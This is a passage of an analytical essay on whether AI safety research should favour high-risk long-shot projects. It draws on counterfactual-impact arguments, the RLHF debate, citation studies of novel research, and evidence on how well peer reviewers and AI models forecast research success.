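A Pareto distribution with an alpha of 1, for example, has an infinite average, because each tenfold range of impact contributes the same amount to the average and the ranges never end. If the least effective project lowers the risk by 0.001 points and none can lower it by more than 20 points, the average becomes 0.001 × (1 + ln 20,000), or about 0.011 points. Raising the ceiling from 20 points to 100 would increase the average by only 15%.

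Impact can still be very unequal below the ceiling. If one project lowers the risk by 10 points and 999 others lower it by 0.001 points each, the best project accounts for 91% of the total reduction and has 10,000 times the impact of any other.

The ceiling does rule out the argument that a large enough payoff can justify any chance of success, however small. Suppose an incremental project is certain to lower the risk by 0.01 points. A long shot that uses the same resources can be worth at most 2,000 times as much if it succeeds, so it needs at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of success to match the incremental project. If the incremental project lowers the risk by 0.1 points, the minimum is 1 in 200. These are minimums because they assume that success would eliminate the risk entirely. One participant in Sempere's experiment guessed that a year of Paul Christiano's work reduces existential risk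 by 0.03%. If that means percentage points, a long shot that uses the same resources as a year of his work would need at least a 1 in 667 chance of eliminating a 20% risk.

Other people's progress limits how much risk a new project can remove. If their work will cut the risk from 20% to 5% anyway, a new project can remove at most 5 percentage points. For the same reason, equally good projects can have unequal effects. Three independent safeguards that each halve the remaining risk would take it from 20% to 10%, then to 5% and then to 2.5%, so the first removes four times as much risk as the last. Counting the lives at stake doesn't strengthen the case for a long shot over other projects, because it multiplies the value of every project equally.

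### What would have happened anyway

In his reply to Pace, Ngo accepts that success has become more heavy-tailed but doubts that impact has, because someone else would often have done similar work. Without Newton there would still have been Leibniz, and without Facebook, MySpace. He expects that the replacements would usually have been only slightly worse. In a global market a slightly better product can win most of the customers, so its founders' wealth is far out of proportion to the difference they made.

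A result has less impact if someone else would have produced it later, but accounting for this doesn't always make impact more equal across results. If every result would otherwise have arrived a year later, each would be worth one year of its benefits, and the distribution would keep its shape. Impact becomes more equal if the most valuable results also attract the most rivals, and less equal if most results have a ready substitute but a few important ones have none.

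Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to find out how often breakthroughs have substitutes. They used the disruption index, which for each paper is

D = (Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj + Nk).

Ni is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nj is the number that cite both, and Nk is the number that cite only the references. D is close to 1 when researchers cite the new paper and stop citing what it built on. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 journal articles published between 1900 and 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2. They grouped articles that shared a most-cited reference and treated each group as a multiple discovery. One of their examples is the pair of papers from 1936 and 1937 in which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

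The group sizes had a long tail. If breakthroughs occurred independently and at a constant rate, the sizes would follow a Poisson distribution, in which large groups are very rare. The same long tail appeared in two historical lists of multiple discoveries, with 264 and 1,434 cases, and in 880 cases from a public archive of protein structures. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, though funding and infrastructure affect how and when they happen.

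The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Two papers can displace the same reference without making the same discovery. As a check, the team compared the fields of disruptive papers with those of their most-cited references. The fields matched 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% expected by chance. But the fields are as broad as molecular biology, so papers in the same field may answer different questions. A long tail is also compatible with most breakthroughs having no twin.

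Not all the examples are convincing. The team treats Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as independent of Watson and Crick's, although Watson and Crick had relied on Franklin's data. The method also doesn't measure how long the world would have waited for the second discovery, which determines the counterfactual impact of the first. And it leaves out conference papers, where much machine learning research appears.

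The replacement objection doesn't apply to a neglected long shot if nobody else would finish the work before people need it. Suppose that other researchers would produce an equivalent result once every ten years on average, and that it is useful only within the next five. The chance that nobody else produces it in time is e^(−0.5), or 61%. If they would produce one every year, the chance is under 1%. The long tail suggests that these rates differ greatly between topics, so the best guide is to count the people working on the specific problem, including those using different methods that would serve the same purpose. It also helps to ask whether companies will need a solution to sell their products, since that would give them a reason to pay for one.

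The replacement could also be an AI system. Another commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that perhaps half of the people who start seriously working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with frontier AI systems at research. If an AI system could soon do a project cheaply, doing it now only brings the result forward. Having the result sooner may still be very valuable if developers need it to tell whether they can trust the AI system that would have done the work.

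### Projects that do harm

The argument so far has assumed that the worst a project can do is fail. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the usual reasons for expecting a few charitable projects to do enormous good are also reasons to expect a few to do enormous harm, which they call the other heavy tail. One of their arguments is that if you take on an important problem, you may crowd out someone more competent who would have solved it. The harm is then as large as the good you would have done by succeeding, though probably less likely.

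The lognormal argument is harder to apply to alignment. A product of positive factors is always positive, so the multiplicative model can explain why some effects are very large but not why any are harmful. A heavy left tail also requires that ambitious projects have a real chance of backfiring, which is plausible in alignment. Methods that make AI systems easier to control also make them more useful, which can speed up their development. And a convincing but flawed safety method might persuade a developer to release a dangerous system. The maximum harm can also exceed the maximum benefit, since a project can lower a 20% risk by at most 20 percentage points but could raise it by as much as 80.

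A small chance of harm matters more for a long shot than for an incremental project, because the long shot's chance of success is also small. A project with a 5% chance of lowering the risk by one point has an expected value of 0.05 points. If it also has a 3% chance of raising the risk by one point, its expected value falls to 0.02 points. Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that a class of projects can be harmful on balance even if nearly all of them do good, so we can't judge the class by its most famous success.

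Some people think AI safety itself may be such a class. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that efforts to recruit people to work on existential risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They thought that if those companies count, such efforts have probably done far more harm than good. The post's author replied that anyone who blames recruitment for the companies must also credit it for the wider movement against catastrophic risks, and expected the world would be worse off without both. Neither had a measurement to settle the disagreement.

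### The case of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the clearest example of a widely adopted alignment method. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the original model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, and the company later used it to train ChatGPT. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch.

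RLHF is far out in the right tail when measured by adoption, but it is much less clear whether it reduced the risk of catastrophe. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argues that the early work had significant value because it is hard to make progress on more difficult alignment problems before implementing the basic solution and seeing where it fails. More ambitious proposals also use many of the same components. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers.

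Christiano accepts that RLHF made AI more useful and so sped up its development, but thinks the effect was small. His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the effect was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT had added around $10 billion to investment in AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure once Habryka explained that he put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. But Christiano thought ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka's estimate was closer to 8–16 weeks, because he expected the extra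 money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does.

They also disagreed about whether ChatGPT had needed RLHF. Christiano thought training it on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka thought this would have been much more laborious and would have given OpenAI less control over what the model said. He later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF. It behaved so erratically that he considered it commercially unviable. However, the claim that it was trained without RLHF was an outsider's guess, and another commenter thought poor training data could explain the difference from ChatGPT.

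The replacement objection applies to the harm as well as the good. Christiano was confident that someone else would have developed RLHF by the time it mattered commercially. A critic answered that his work must then have been neutral overall, since the same thing would have happened without it. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". He can claim more benefit than harm without contradicting himself only if safety researchers gained from having RLHF early and commercial AI products arrived at about the same time as they would have anyway.

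Having RLHF early helped less than Christiano had hoped. He had expected follow-up methods such as debate to start giving interesting results on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact, since researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked at a smaller scale.

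RLHF doesn't clearly support the case for long shots either. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, and the first project was surprisingly successful. In that sense it was a risky bet that paid off. But Christiano saw RLHF as the basic step that would make more ambitious methods possible, and developers adopted it long before those methods were ready.

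## Checking whether riskier projects pay more on average

RLHF was a risky project that succeeded, but one success isn't enough to show that risky projects do better in general. To test the third premise, we need to compare the average results of risky and safe projects, including those that failed.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose an incremental project succeeds with probability p, a long shot succeeds with probability q, and failure yields nothing. The two have equal expected value when the long shot's success is worth p/q times as much as the incremental project's. For example, success must be worth eight times as much for a project with a 10% chance of succeeding as for one with an 80% chance.

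Costs and partial successes change the ratio. If the long shot costs three times as much, the ratio rises from 8 to 24, because the same money would pay for three incremental projects. If a failed long shot still produces a fifth of the value of an incremental success, failures contribute 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of the 0.8 that the long shot has to match, and the ratio falls to 6.2.

The calculation also works in reverse. If successful risky projects have twice the impact of successful safe ones, they need to succeed only half as often to have the same average impact. This direction suits most of the evidence better, because researchers can count the citations of published papers but rarely know how many projects never led to a paper.

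### Citations to risky and safe projects

The most direct test comes from biomedical chemistry. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, analysed 6,455,756 abstracts published between 1934 and 2008, each tagged with at least two chemicals. They built a network that linked two chemicals once they had appeared together in a paper. By 2008 it contained 181,078 chemicals and about 85 million links.

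They then sorted papers into three types of project. A repeat project involves only links already in the network. A new project adds at least one link between known chemicals, as a 2007 paper did by showing that a peptide protects neurons against kainic acid, a toxin. A jump project introduces at least one chemical that the network didn't contain. Most research stays close to what is known. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of published links were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% were jumps.

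Riskier papers attracted more attention. Among papers from 1983 to 2002, repeat projects averaged 8.38 citations in the three years after publication, new projects 11.00 and jump projects 12.90. If the aim is to maximise expected citations and an unpublished project earns none, a new project matches a repeat project when

11.00 × p(new) = 8.38 × p(repeat).

So p(new) must be at least 0.76 times p(repeat). The same calculation gives 0.65 for jump projects. If 80% of repeat projects lead to a paper, at least 61% of new projects and 52% of jump projects would have to lead to one.

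Foster and his co-authors thought that new and jump projects are probably more than 24% and 35% less likely to succeed, respectively, than repeat projects. They therefore concluded that the safe strategy very probably earns more citations on average. They judged these failure rates rather than measuring them, because their data include only projects that produced a paper. Their judgment is plausible for laboratory work, but some risky projects that failed may still have led to papers. A team that fails to establish a new link might publish what it learned about known ones. That paper would count as a repeat project, so the safe strategy would get credit for the value of the risky attempt.

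The difference in impact is small, whatever the failure rates are. A published jump paper has about 1.5 times the citations of a repeat paper, but a project with a 10% chance of success needs eight times the impact of one with an 80% chance to match its expected impact. Studying a new chemical is only a mild risk, though, and an average over all such papers can't rule out a much larger impact for the rare attempt to found a new field. Anyone proposing such an attempt needs a separate argument for that larger impact.

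### If value rises faster than citations

Citations may understate the value of a breakthrough. If a paper with 1,000 citations is worth far more than ten papers with 100 each, comparing average citations undervalues risky work. We can test how much this matters by assuming that value rises with the square of citations.

If value rises as the square of citations, average value depends on the spread of citations as well as their mean. The simplest assumption is that citations to new and jump papers have the same distribution as citations to repeat papers, but scaled up. The break-even success rates are then the squares of the original ones. If value rises more slowly than citations, for example as their square root, risky projects have to succeed more often to break even.

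| Project type | Mean citations | Break-even, value as square root | Break-even, value as citations | Break-even, value as square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New | 11.00 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Jump | 12.90 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

If value is proportional to the square of citations, a jump project is the better bet when it succeeds more than 42% as often as a repeat project. That could easily be true, so the safe strategy is no longer clearly better. But a jump project that succeeds only an eighth as often is still the worse bet. It would match the repeat project only if value rose as nearly the fifth power of citations.

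Risky projects would be worth more if their citations had a wider spread. Foster and colleagues found that citations varied more for the rarer strategies, but they don't give the spread for each type of project. If citations were lognormal with a sigma of 1.14 for repeat papers and 1.3 for jump papers, the break-even rate for jumps under squared value would fall from 0.42 to 0.29. When value is squared, a modest difference in the tail matters about as much as the difference in average citations.

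Prizes are another way to look for value that average citations miss. Foster's team examined 241,176 papers that 7,594 winners of 137 prizes wrote in the 30 years before their awards. The winners introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists, and the winners of the most elite prizes also made more new links between closely related chemicals. The team concluded that an occasional gamble on extraordinary success best explains why scientists take as many risks as they do.

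This is evidence that risky work helps scientists reach the top, but it is weaker than it looks because it starts from prizewinners and leaves out projects that were never published. For example, if 10% of all published papers are risky, compared with 15% of prizewinners' papers, a published risky paper is about 1.6 times as likely as a published safe one to be a prizewinner's. But if risky projects are only half as likely to be published, the conclusion reverses, and a risky project is about 0.8 times as likely as a safe one to become a prizewinner's paper. Prizewinners may also have had more money or better judgment, which would let them succeed with risks that wouldn't work for others.

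### Unusual combinations of ideas

Other researchers measure a paper's novelty by which earlier work it combines. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, studied 17.9 million papers from all fields of science. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often the pair appeared together across all papers with how often it would if citations were shuffled at random. They called a paper conventional if its median pair was more common than that of most papers, and novel if its most unusual tenth of pairs were rarer than chance would predict.

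A "hit" was a paper in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication. Among papers from the 1990s, the hit rates were:

| | Novel tail | No novel tail |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional overall | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional overall | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Adding some novelty to otherwise conventional work raised the hit rate by more than half. If only hits matter, such a project would be worth as much on average as a purely conventional one even if it reached publication only 64% as often. But papers that were novel and less conventional overall had a lower hit rate than conventional papers with no novelty, even before counting projects that never reached publication. This supports Ngo's point that an ambitious goal doesn't require unusual methods throughout.

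However, these results are about novelty, which differs from a low chance of success. A project that was almost certain to work can still produce a paper that combines unusual sources, and an attempt to prove a famous theorem can fail for years while citing only standard references.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan looked at risk more directly in *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017). They took 661,643 papers published in 2001 and checked whether each cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together since 1980. They gave a new pair more weight if its two journals had rarely been cited alongside the same other journals. They classed the top-scoring 1% of papers in each field as highly novel and compared them with the roughly 89% of papers that had no new pair, adjusting for field, number of authors, international collaboration and length of reference list.

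Over 15 years, highly novel papers received about 16% more citations on average, and their citation counts varied more. Their odds of being in the top 10% rather than the middle 80% were 18% higher, and their odds of being in the bottom 10% were 15% higher. Their odds of being among the 1% most-cited papers were 57% higher.

The break-even rate therefore depends on how we value papers. If value is proportional to citations, a highly novel project must succeed at least 86% as often as a conventional one to break even. If value is proportional to citations squared, the higher average and wider spread of citations to novel papers lower the rate to between 64% and 75%, depending on how dispersed citations to conventional papers are. If only the top 1% of papers count, the rate is 64%.

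Novelty's advantage is much larger in the unadjusted figures. About 3.14% of highly novel papers reached the top 1%, compared with 0.90% of papers with no new pairs, which would give a break-even rate of 29%. But papers with long reference lists are more likely to contain a new pair and tend to receive more citations, so novelty doesn't explain all of this gap. The adjusted figure is more reliable, although the adjustment may remove some of novelty's real advantage if novel projects need larger teams.

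The study's way of identifying novelty could also overstate the average impact of novel papers. In the main analysis, a new pair counted only if another paper reused it within three years, which excludes combinations that nobody took up. The results held without this condition, but the measure still covers only published papers.

Recognition also came late. Highly novel papers had 27% lower odds of being in the top 1% one year after publication, no clear difference by the third year, and 15% higher odds by the fourth. The advantage came almost entirely from citations in other fields. Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields, but no higher odds of being among those most cited within their own.

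Foster and colleagues counted citations for only three years, so they may have underestimated how many citations risky projects receive. But even if a longer count doubled the average for jump papers and left the average for repeat papers unchanged, jump projects would still need to succeed about a third as often as repeat projects to match their average citations per project. Late recognition also makes a result less valuable when it is useful only before a deadline. An alignment method that developers ignore for ten years may be worth little even if it eventually becomes famous.

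*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* makes a stronger claim for novelty. It reports that up to half of outsized impact in science and technology could be predicted from how improbable the work looked under models of future research. The most surprising successes tended to come from scientists who took ideas from their own discipline into a distant one. Its data, too, include only papers that passed peer review, so they can't show how many similar attempts failed.

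### Moving to a new field

Despite those successful outsiders, researchers who move into unfamiliar fields seem to do worse on average. A 2025 *Nature* study describes a "pivot penalty", in which scientists' new work has less impact the further they move from their earlier research. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of the research, the reviewer praises its data and broad applicability but thinks it underexplores the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also worries about when rewards arrive and about measuring how far scientists have moved by journal instead of field. If outsiders' work takes longer to gain recognition, as highly novel papers do, counting citations too early would exaggerate the penalty.

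The penalty appears even among people who have little reputation or expertise to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that PhD applicants who are changing discipline are at a disadvantage. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of that disadvantage. Those who enrol after changing discipline graduate less often than other students, and they are no more likely to have an outstanding publication record or produce very highly cited work.

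That last result is the most relevant to long shots, because the reason to risk moving would be a small chance of exceptional success. If admissions committees hold these applicants to a higher standard, those they admit should be unusually strong, which makes the lack of an advantage more surprising.

Both findings can be true. Outsiders may produce many of the most surprising successes even if most people who change fields do worse than they would have done in their original field. Someone deciding whether to move needs to know what happens to everyone who moves, which can't be learned from a study that starts from successes. Changing fields is also different from choosing a long shot, since a physicist who takes up alignment might do quite conventional work, and an experienced alignment researcher might try something nobody expects to succeed.

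### Why the usual mix of projects may not be the best one

The mix of safe and risky projects depends partly on which scientists get jobs and train students, so the popularity of safe projects doesn't by itself show that they are better. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated a community of 100 labs to see how this selection process could favour one kind of research over another.

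Each lab is either conservative or risk-taking. A conservative project succeeds 80% of the time and earns one unit of credit, which stands for rewards such as citations, awards and status. A successful risky project earns between 2 and 20 units, depending on the simulation. Risk-taking labs differ in how often they succeed. Between a quarter and half of them never succeed, and even the best succeed less often than a conservative lab. In each round, the labs attempt projects and accumulate credit. The oldest lab in a random sample then closes, and the lab with the most credit in another sample produces a new lab, run by one of its students.

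In one set of simulations, risk-taking labs could take over even when risky projects had a lower expected payoff. When a risky success earned 10 units, the expected payoff at the start was 0.5 units for a risky project and 0.8 for a conservative one, yet the two kinds of lab took over equally often. When the expected payoffs were nearly equal, risk-takers took over every time. This happened because only the labs with the most credit reproduce. Risk-taking labs have more variable results, so they are overrepresented among the top labs, and their many failures have little effect on who trains the next generation. Stronger competition made risk-taking more common because it gave even more weight to the top labs.

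Conservative labs did better when risky success was hard to pass on. A student can usually continue an adviser's routine research but may not be able to repeat a brilliant discovery. When students of successful risk-takers had no better odds than other risk-takers, their lineages tended to die out. With a payoff of 7 units for a risky success, conservative labs usually won in this case. Risk-takers became more likely to win as more students inherited their adviser's success rate.

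O'Connor presents this as a model of how such a trend could arise, not as a measurement of any real field. In the model, a strategy can spread or disappear for reasons other than its average value. This offers another explanation for why scientists take more risks than citations seem to justify. Foster's team attributed this to the hope of exceptional achievement, but in the model risk-taking can spread even if nobody chooses it for that reason.

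Other incentives encourage caution. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), an account of the Foster study, gives the example of a young researcher who must publish frequently and so favours incremental experiments that journals are more likely to accept. Gross and Bergstrom (2024) use an economic model to explain why this is hard to correct. The scientific community can see discoveries but can't directly observe how risky a project was or how much effort went into it. Rewarding only discoveries discourages risk-taking because it leaves researchers' livelihoods to chance. But protecting everyone who fails weakens the incentive to work hard, because a failed gamble can look the same as a lack of effort.

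There is some evidence that scientists don't adjust their choices much when the opportunities change. In the chemical network, the number of possible new links grew from 22 times the number of known links in 1983 to 188 times in 2008, yet the share of published links that were new hardly changed. Most possible links are probably worthless, so this doesn't prove that scientists explored too little, but it would be a coincidence if almost the same mix of new and known links had been best throughout.

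Even accurate averages wouldn't settle what to fund next. The next long shot may be much worse than the average if researchers have already taken the most promising ones, or better if career incentives have kept people away from good ones. So when few people are working on an ambitious alignment idea, it's unclear whether others are avoiding it because it would hurt their careers or because they have good reason to think it won't work.

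## Testing whether the best projects can be picked in advance

A poor average record for risky projects doesn't rule out a particular long shot, because the person choosing may know something about it that the average doesn't reflect. The fourth premise is that someone can tell good long shots from bad ones before the results are in.

The objection to this premise is that we can identify the best projects only afterwards. We know that the Green Revolution was worth funding because we have seen its results. If reviewers can't tell in advance which proposal will succeed like that, nobody can act on the fact that research impact is heavy-tailed.

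The objection still matters even if reviewers have some skill. In the earlier example of 100 projects, a shortlist of ten that included the winner raised the average value of a project from 1 unit to about 9. A reviewer who can discard the worse half, but can't rank the rest, raises it only to 1.9. So most of the gain depends on telling the best projects from the merely good ones, which may be a different skill from spotting bad ones.

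To answer the objection, we would need forecasts recorded before anyone knew the results, for a set of projects that includes failures. We would then compare the forecasts with how much each project eventually mattered, rather than with whether other experts liked it. The forecasts should beat simple alternatives, such as picking at random or going by the applicants' track records. They should also be accurate at the top of the distribution, since a forecaster could rank the bottom 99% of projects perfectly and still miss all of the most important ones. No existing test meets all of these requirements, but several meet some of them.

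### Conference reviewers

The best-known test of reviewers in machine learning took place in 2014 at NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field. Cortes and Lawrence, the conference's programme chairs, ran the experiment and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly selected about 10% of the 1,678 submissions and sent each to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers, including only about half of those the other accepted. Two committees choosing a quarter of the papers at random would have agreed on about a quarter of their choices.

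The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. If the committees' errors were independent, neither set of scores could have a correlation above about 0.74 (the square root of 0.55) with a paper's eventual impact. But Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees can agree without being accurate, as they would if both chose papers by the number of references.

Seven years later, they compared the scores with the logarithm of each paper's citations. The correlation between the two is a direct estimate of foresight as defined here. It was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

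Part of the reason these figures are so low is restricted range. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but it is a much weaker guide to who will do well among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, accepted papers all have high scores, so there is little variation left for citations to correlate with. If R is the correlation among all submissions, and u is the standard deviation of scores within a group divided by the standard deviation among all submissions, the correlation within the group is

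r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²).

If scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.49 times the overall figure in the top quarter and 0.73 times in the bottom three quarters. An overall correlation of 0.3 would then shrink to 0.15 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones. Cortes and Lawrence found 0.05 among accepted papers, with a standard error of 0.05, and 0.22 among rejected ones. Restricted range therefore explains some of the difference between the two groups, but probably not all of it. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

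Pooling the two groups makes the correlation look strong but doesn't solve the problem, because acceptance itself probably brings a paper more readers and so more citations. The 584 rejected papers that couldn't be traced may also have differed from the rest. An overall correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 is consistent with at least one of the two results. That range would apply to someone choosing from all the proposals received, and someone choosing from a shortlist of strong ones should expect a weaker correlation.

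Reviewers also judged, separately from quality, whether each paper was "different enough from typical submissions to potentially have a major impact" or was incremental, which is closer to what a funder of long shots wants to know. Among accepted papers, these answers had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations, which is better than the quality score but still weak. The correlation between the two committees' answers was only 0.27. The best predictor of citations was how confident reviewers felt in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this confidence reflects how clearly a paper is written, which would help it win citations but is weak evidence that its idea is important.

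### Grant reviewers

Grant reviewers face a choice more like a funder's, because they judge a plan instead of a finished paper. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, gives each application a percentile score, with 0 the best, that ranks it against others reviewed by the same committee. The NIH then funds applications roughly in order of score until the money runs out. Two teams have analysed its records of grants funded between 1980 and 2008 and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

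The first analysis, published in 2015, covered 137,215 grants. It compared grants that the same committee had scored in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's publications, previous grants, experience and institution. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations. The relationship was stronger for the most cited work, with 16% fewer papers in the top 5% by citations, 19% fewer in the top 1% and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%.

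The relationship was also steepest among the best-scored applications. Improving from the 10th percentile to nearly 0 predicted an extra 0.05 top-0.1% papers per grant, as many as the average grant produced. Improving from the 30th to the 20th predicted almost no change. This is the best evidence against the objection, because the scores contained information about the far tail that the applicants' records did not.

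Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained only about 1% of the variance in citations. If you pick one grant at random from those with more citations than the median and one from the rest, the more-cited grant has the better score only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 0, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify only the top 20% of applications, and the agency could then choose among them by lottery or according to its priorities.

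Both analyses can be right. In the reanalysis, grants received an average of 9.6 more citations for each percentile point closer to 0, so the expected difference between a grant with a score of 0 and one with a score of 20 was about 190 citations. That is large compared with the average of 291 for all funded grants, but scores explain little of the variance because citation counts differ so much between individual grants.

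Variance in raw citation counts also depends heavily on a few extremely successful grants. If citations are lognormal and spread about as widely as they are across these grants, a score that explains 1% of the variance in raw counts has a correlation of about 0.15 with their logarithm. This correlation is also lowered because every application in the reanalysis ranked in the top fifth. If the same relationship holds for lower-ranked applications, 0.15 among the top fifth corresponds to about 0.3 among all applications, close to the higher estimate for NeurIPS.

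The first analysis found an equally strong relationship between scores and citations when it compared only grants from the same year. This counts against a possibility raised by Fang and colleagues, that the relationship is partly an artefact of timing because both scores and citation counts improved over the years. A full lottery would also discard useful information, because even in the reanalysis, grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest. Scores were poor predictors of citations only in the range from 3 to 20.

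These records cover only projects that the NIH funded, so they can't show how many good long shots it turned down. About 1% of the funded grants had scores worse than 50, and among these, grants with worse scores tended to get more citations. NIH staff had to choose these grants ahead of better-scored ones, so they may have noticed something that the committee missed. The group is small, but it suggests that people with some discretion can occasionally recognise a project that a committee undervalues.

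### Forecasts of AI experiments

AI research is a closer comparison to alignment work than biomedical grants are. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and AI systems can predict which of two AI research ideas will work better. They collected pairs of competing methods, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safety training), from conference papers that had compared them on at least three benchmarks. The method that won on more benchmarks counted as better. The forecasters read descriptions of the two ideas with the results removed.

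Wen and his co-authors recruited 25 researchers who worked on language models, and had five of them judge which idea was better in each of 45 pairs. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), which is no better than chance. The researchers also didn't agree much. Each sided with the majority 75% of the time on average, compared with the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. Counting only the most accurate researcher on each topic raised the score to 60%, but some of that must be luck, since the same 45 pairs determined who was most accurate. The researchers also often chose wrongly when the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one, which is a reason to be cautious about finding an alignment proposal promising because its mathematics is sophisticated.

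The team fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and equipped it to search for related papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%), only seven more than the researchers. Scores on a test this small have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the comparison doesn't establish which is better. Its 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much firmer evidence that such forecasts are possible. The model was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did, so it wasn't just picking the newer idea.

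The team also tested the model on unpublished ideas for prompting language models. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, and the model had to predict whether it would beat an existing method. The model was right in 21 of 33 comparisons (63.6%). Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence. But it is the most relevant of these results to a funder, because ideas didn't have to be successful enough to publish to be included in the test.

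*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar test with 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. After training, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card predicted 77.1% of the test results correctly, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which was not trained for the task. Both teams counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right idea whichever of the two came first. Random guessing would therefore score about 25% rather than 50%, so GPT-5 was well above chance.

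The small model did worse outside the field it had learned from. On 705 newer pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, its accuracy fell to 45.7%. The best of the team's other models scored 49.1%, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. These scores are above random guessing, but they suggest that much of the skill comes from familiarity with a particular kind of method. A model judging a long shot that opens up a new kind of research would have few earlier results to learn from.

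Mule and colleagues also report that accuracy was 71% when the gap between two ideas was about one standard deviation and 85% when it was two or three. Large differences are therefore easier to predict than small ones, but we can't tell from these results whether the model could find the best idea on a leaderboard.

### Forecasts of citations

Other recent work predicts which papers will become influential, using little more than their titles and abstracts. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers, each matched by field and date, to predict which paper had more citations. Their best model chose correctly in 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, and in 83.1% of 904 pairs from 2025, after its training data ended. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the 1,000 pairs without this training, so a general-purpose model can now do nearly as well as a specialised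 one.

The main test only includes pairs in which one paper has at least twice as many citations as the other and leads by at least 32. It counts a pair with 64 and 32 citations the same as a pair with 6,400 and 32. A model could therefore do well without being able to tell a paper in the top 1% from one in the top 10%, and the main results don't include a measure of accuracy among the most-cited papers. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first. Papers from 2025 had been out for less than two years when the team counted their citations.

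Only one of the three papers from 2026 gives figures for the upper end of the distribution in its main results. In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) trained a model on nearly three million papers from the preprint server where most AI research first appears. For papers from 2021, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with citations over the next five years. If predictions and citations both roughly follow a bell curve once rescaled, the model would put about 72% of random pairs of papers in the right order. Its correlation with PageRank was lower, at 0.47. PageRank gives more weight to citations from influential papers, so it may be a better guide to lasting importance.

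In a separate test, Li and Jacobson ranked 62,555 papers from early 2024 by predicted two-year citations. They compared their model with two older general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Hermes 3.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Average precision for the top 5% | Share of citations held by its top-ranked 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAI | 0.58 | 0.43 | 36.7% |
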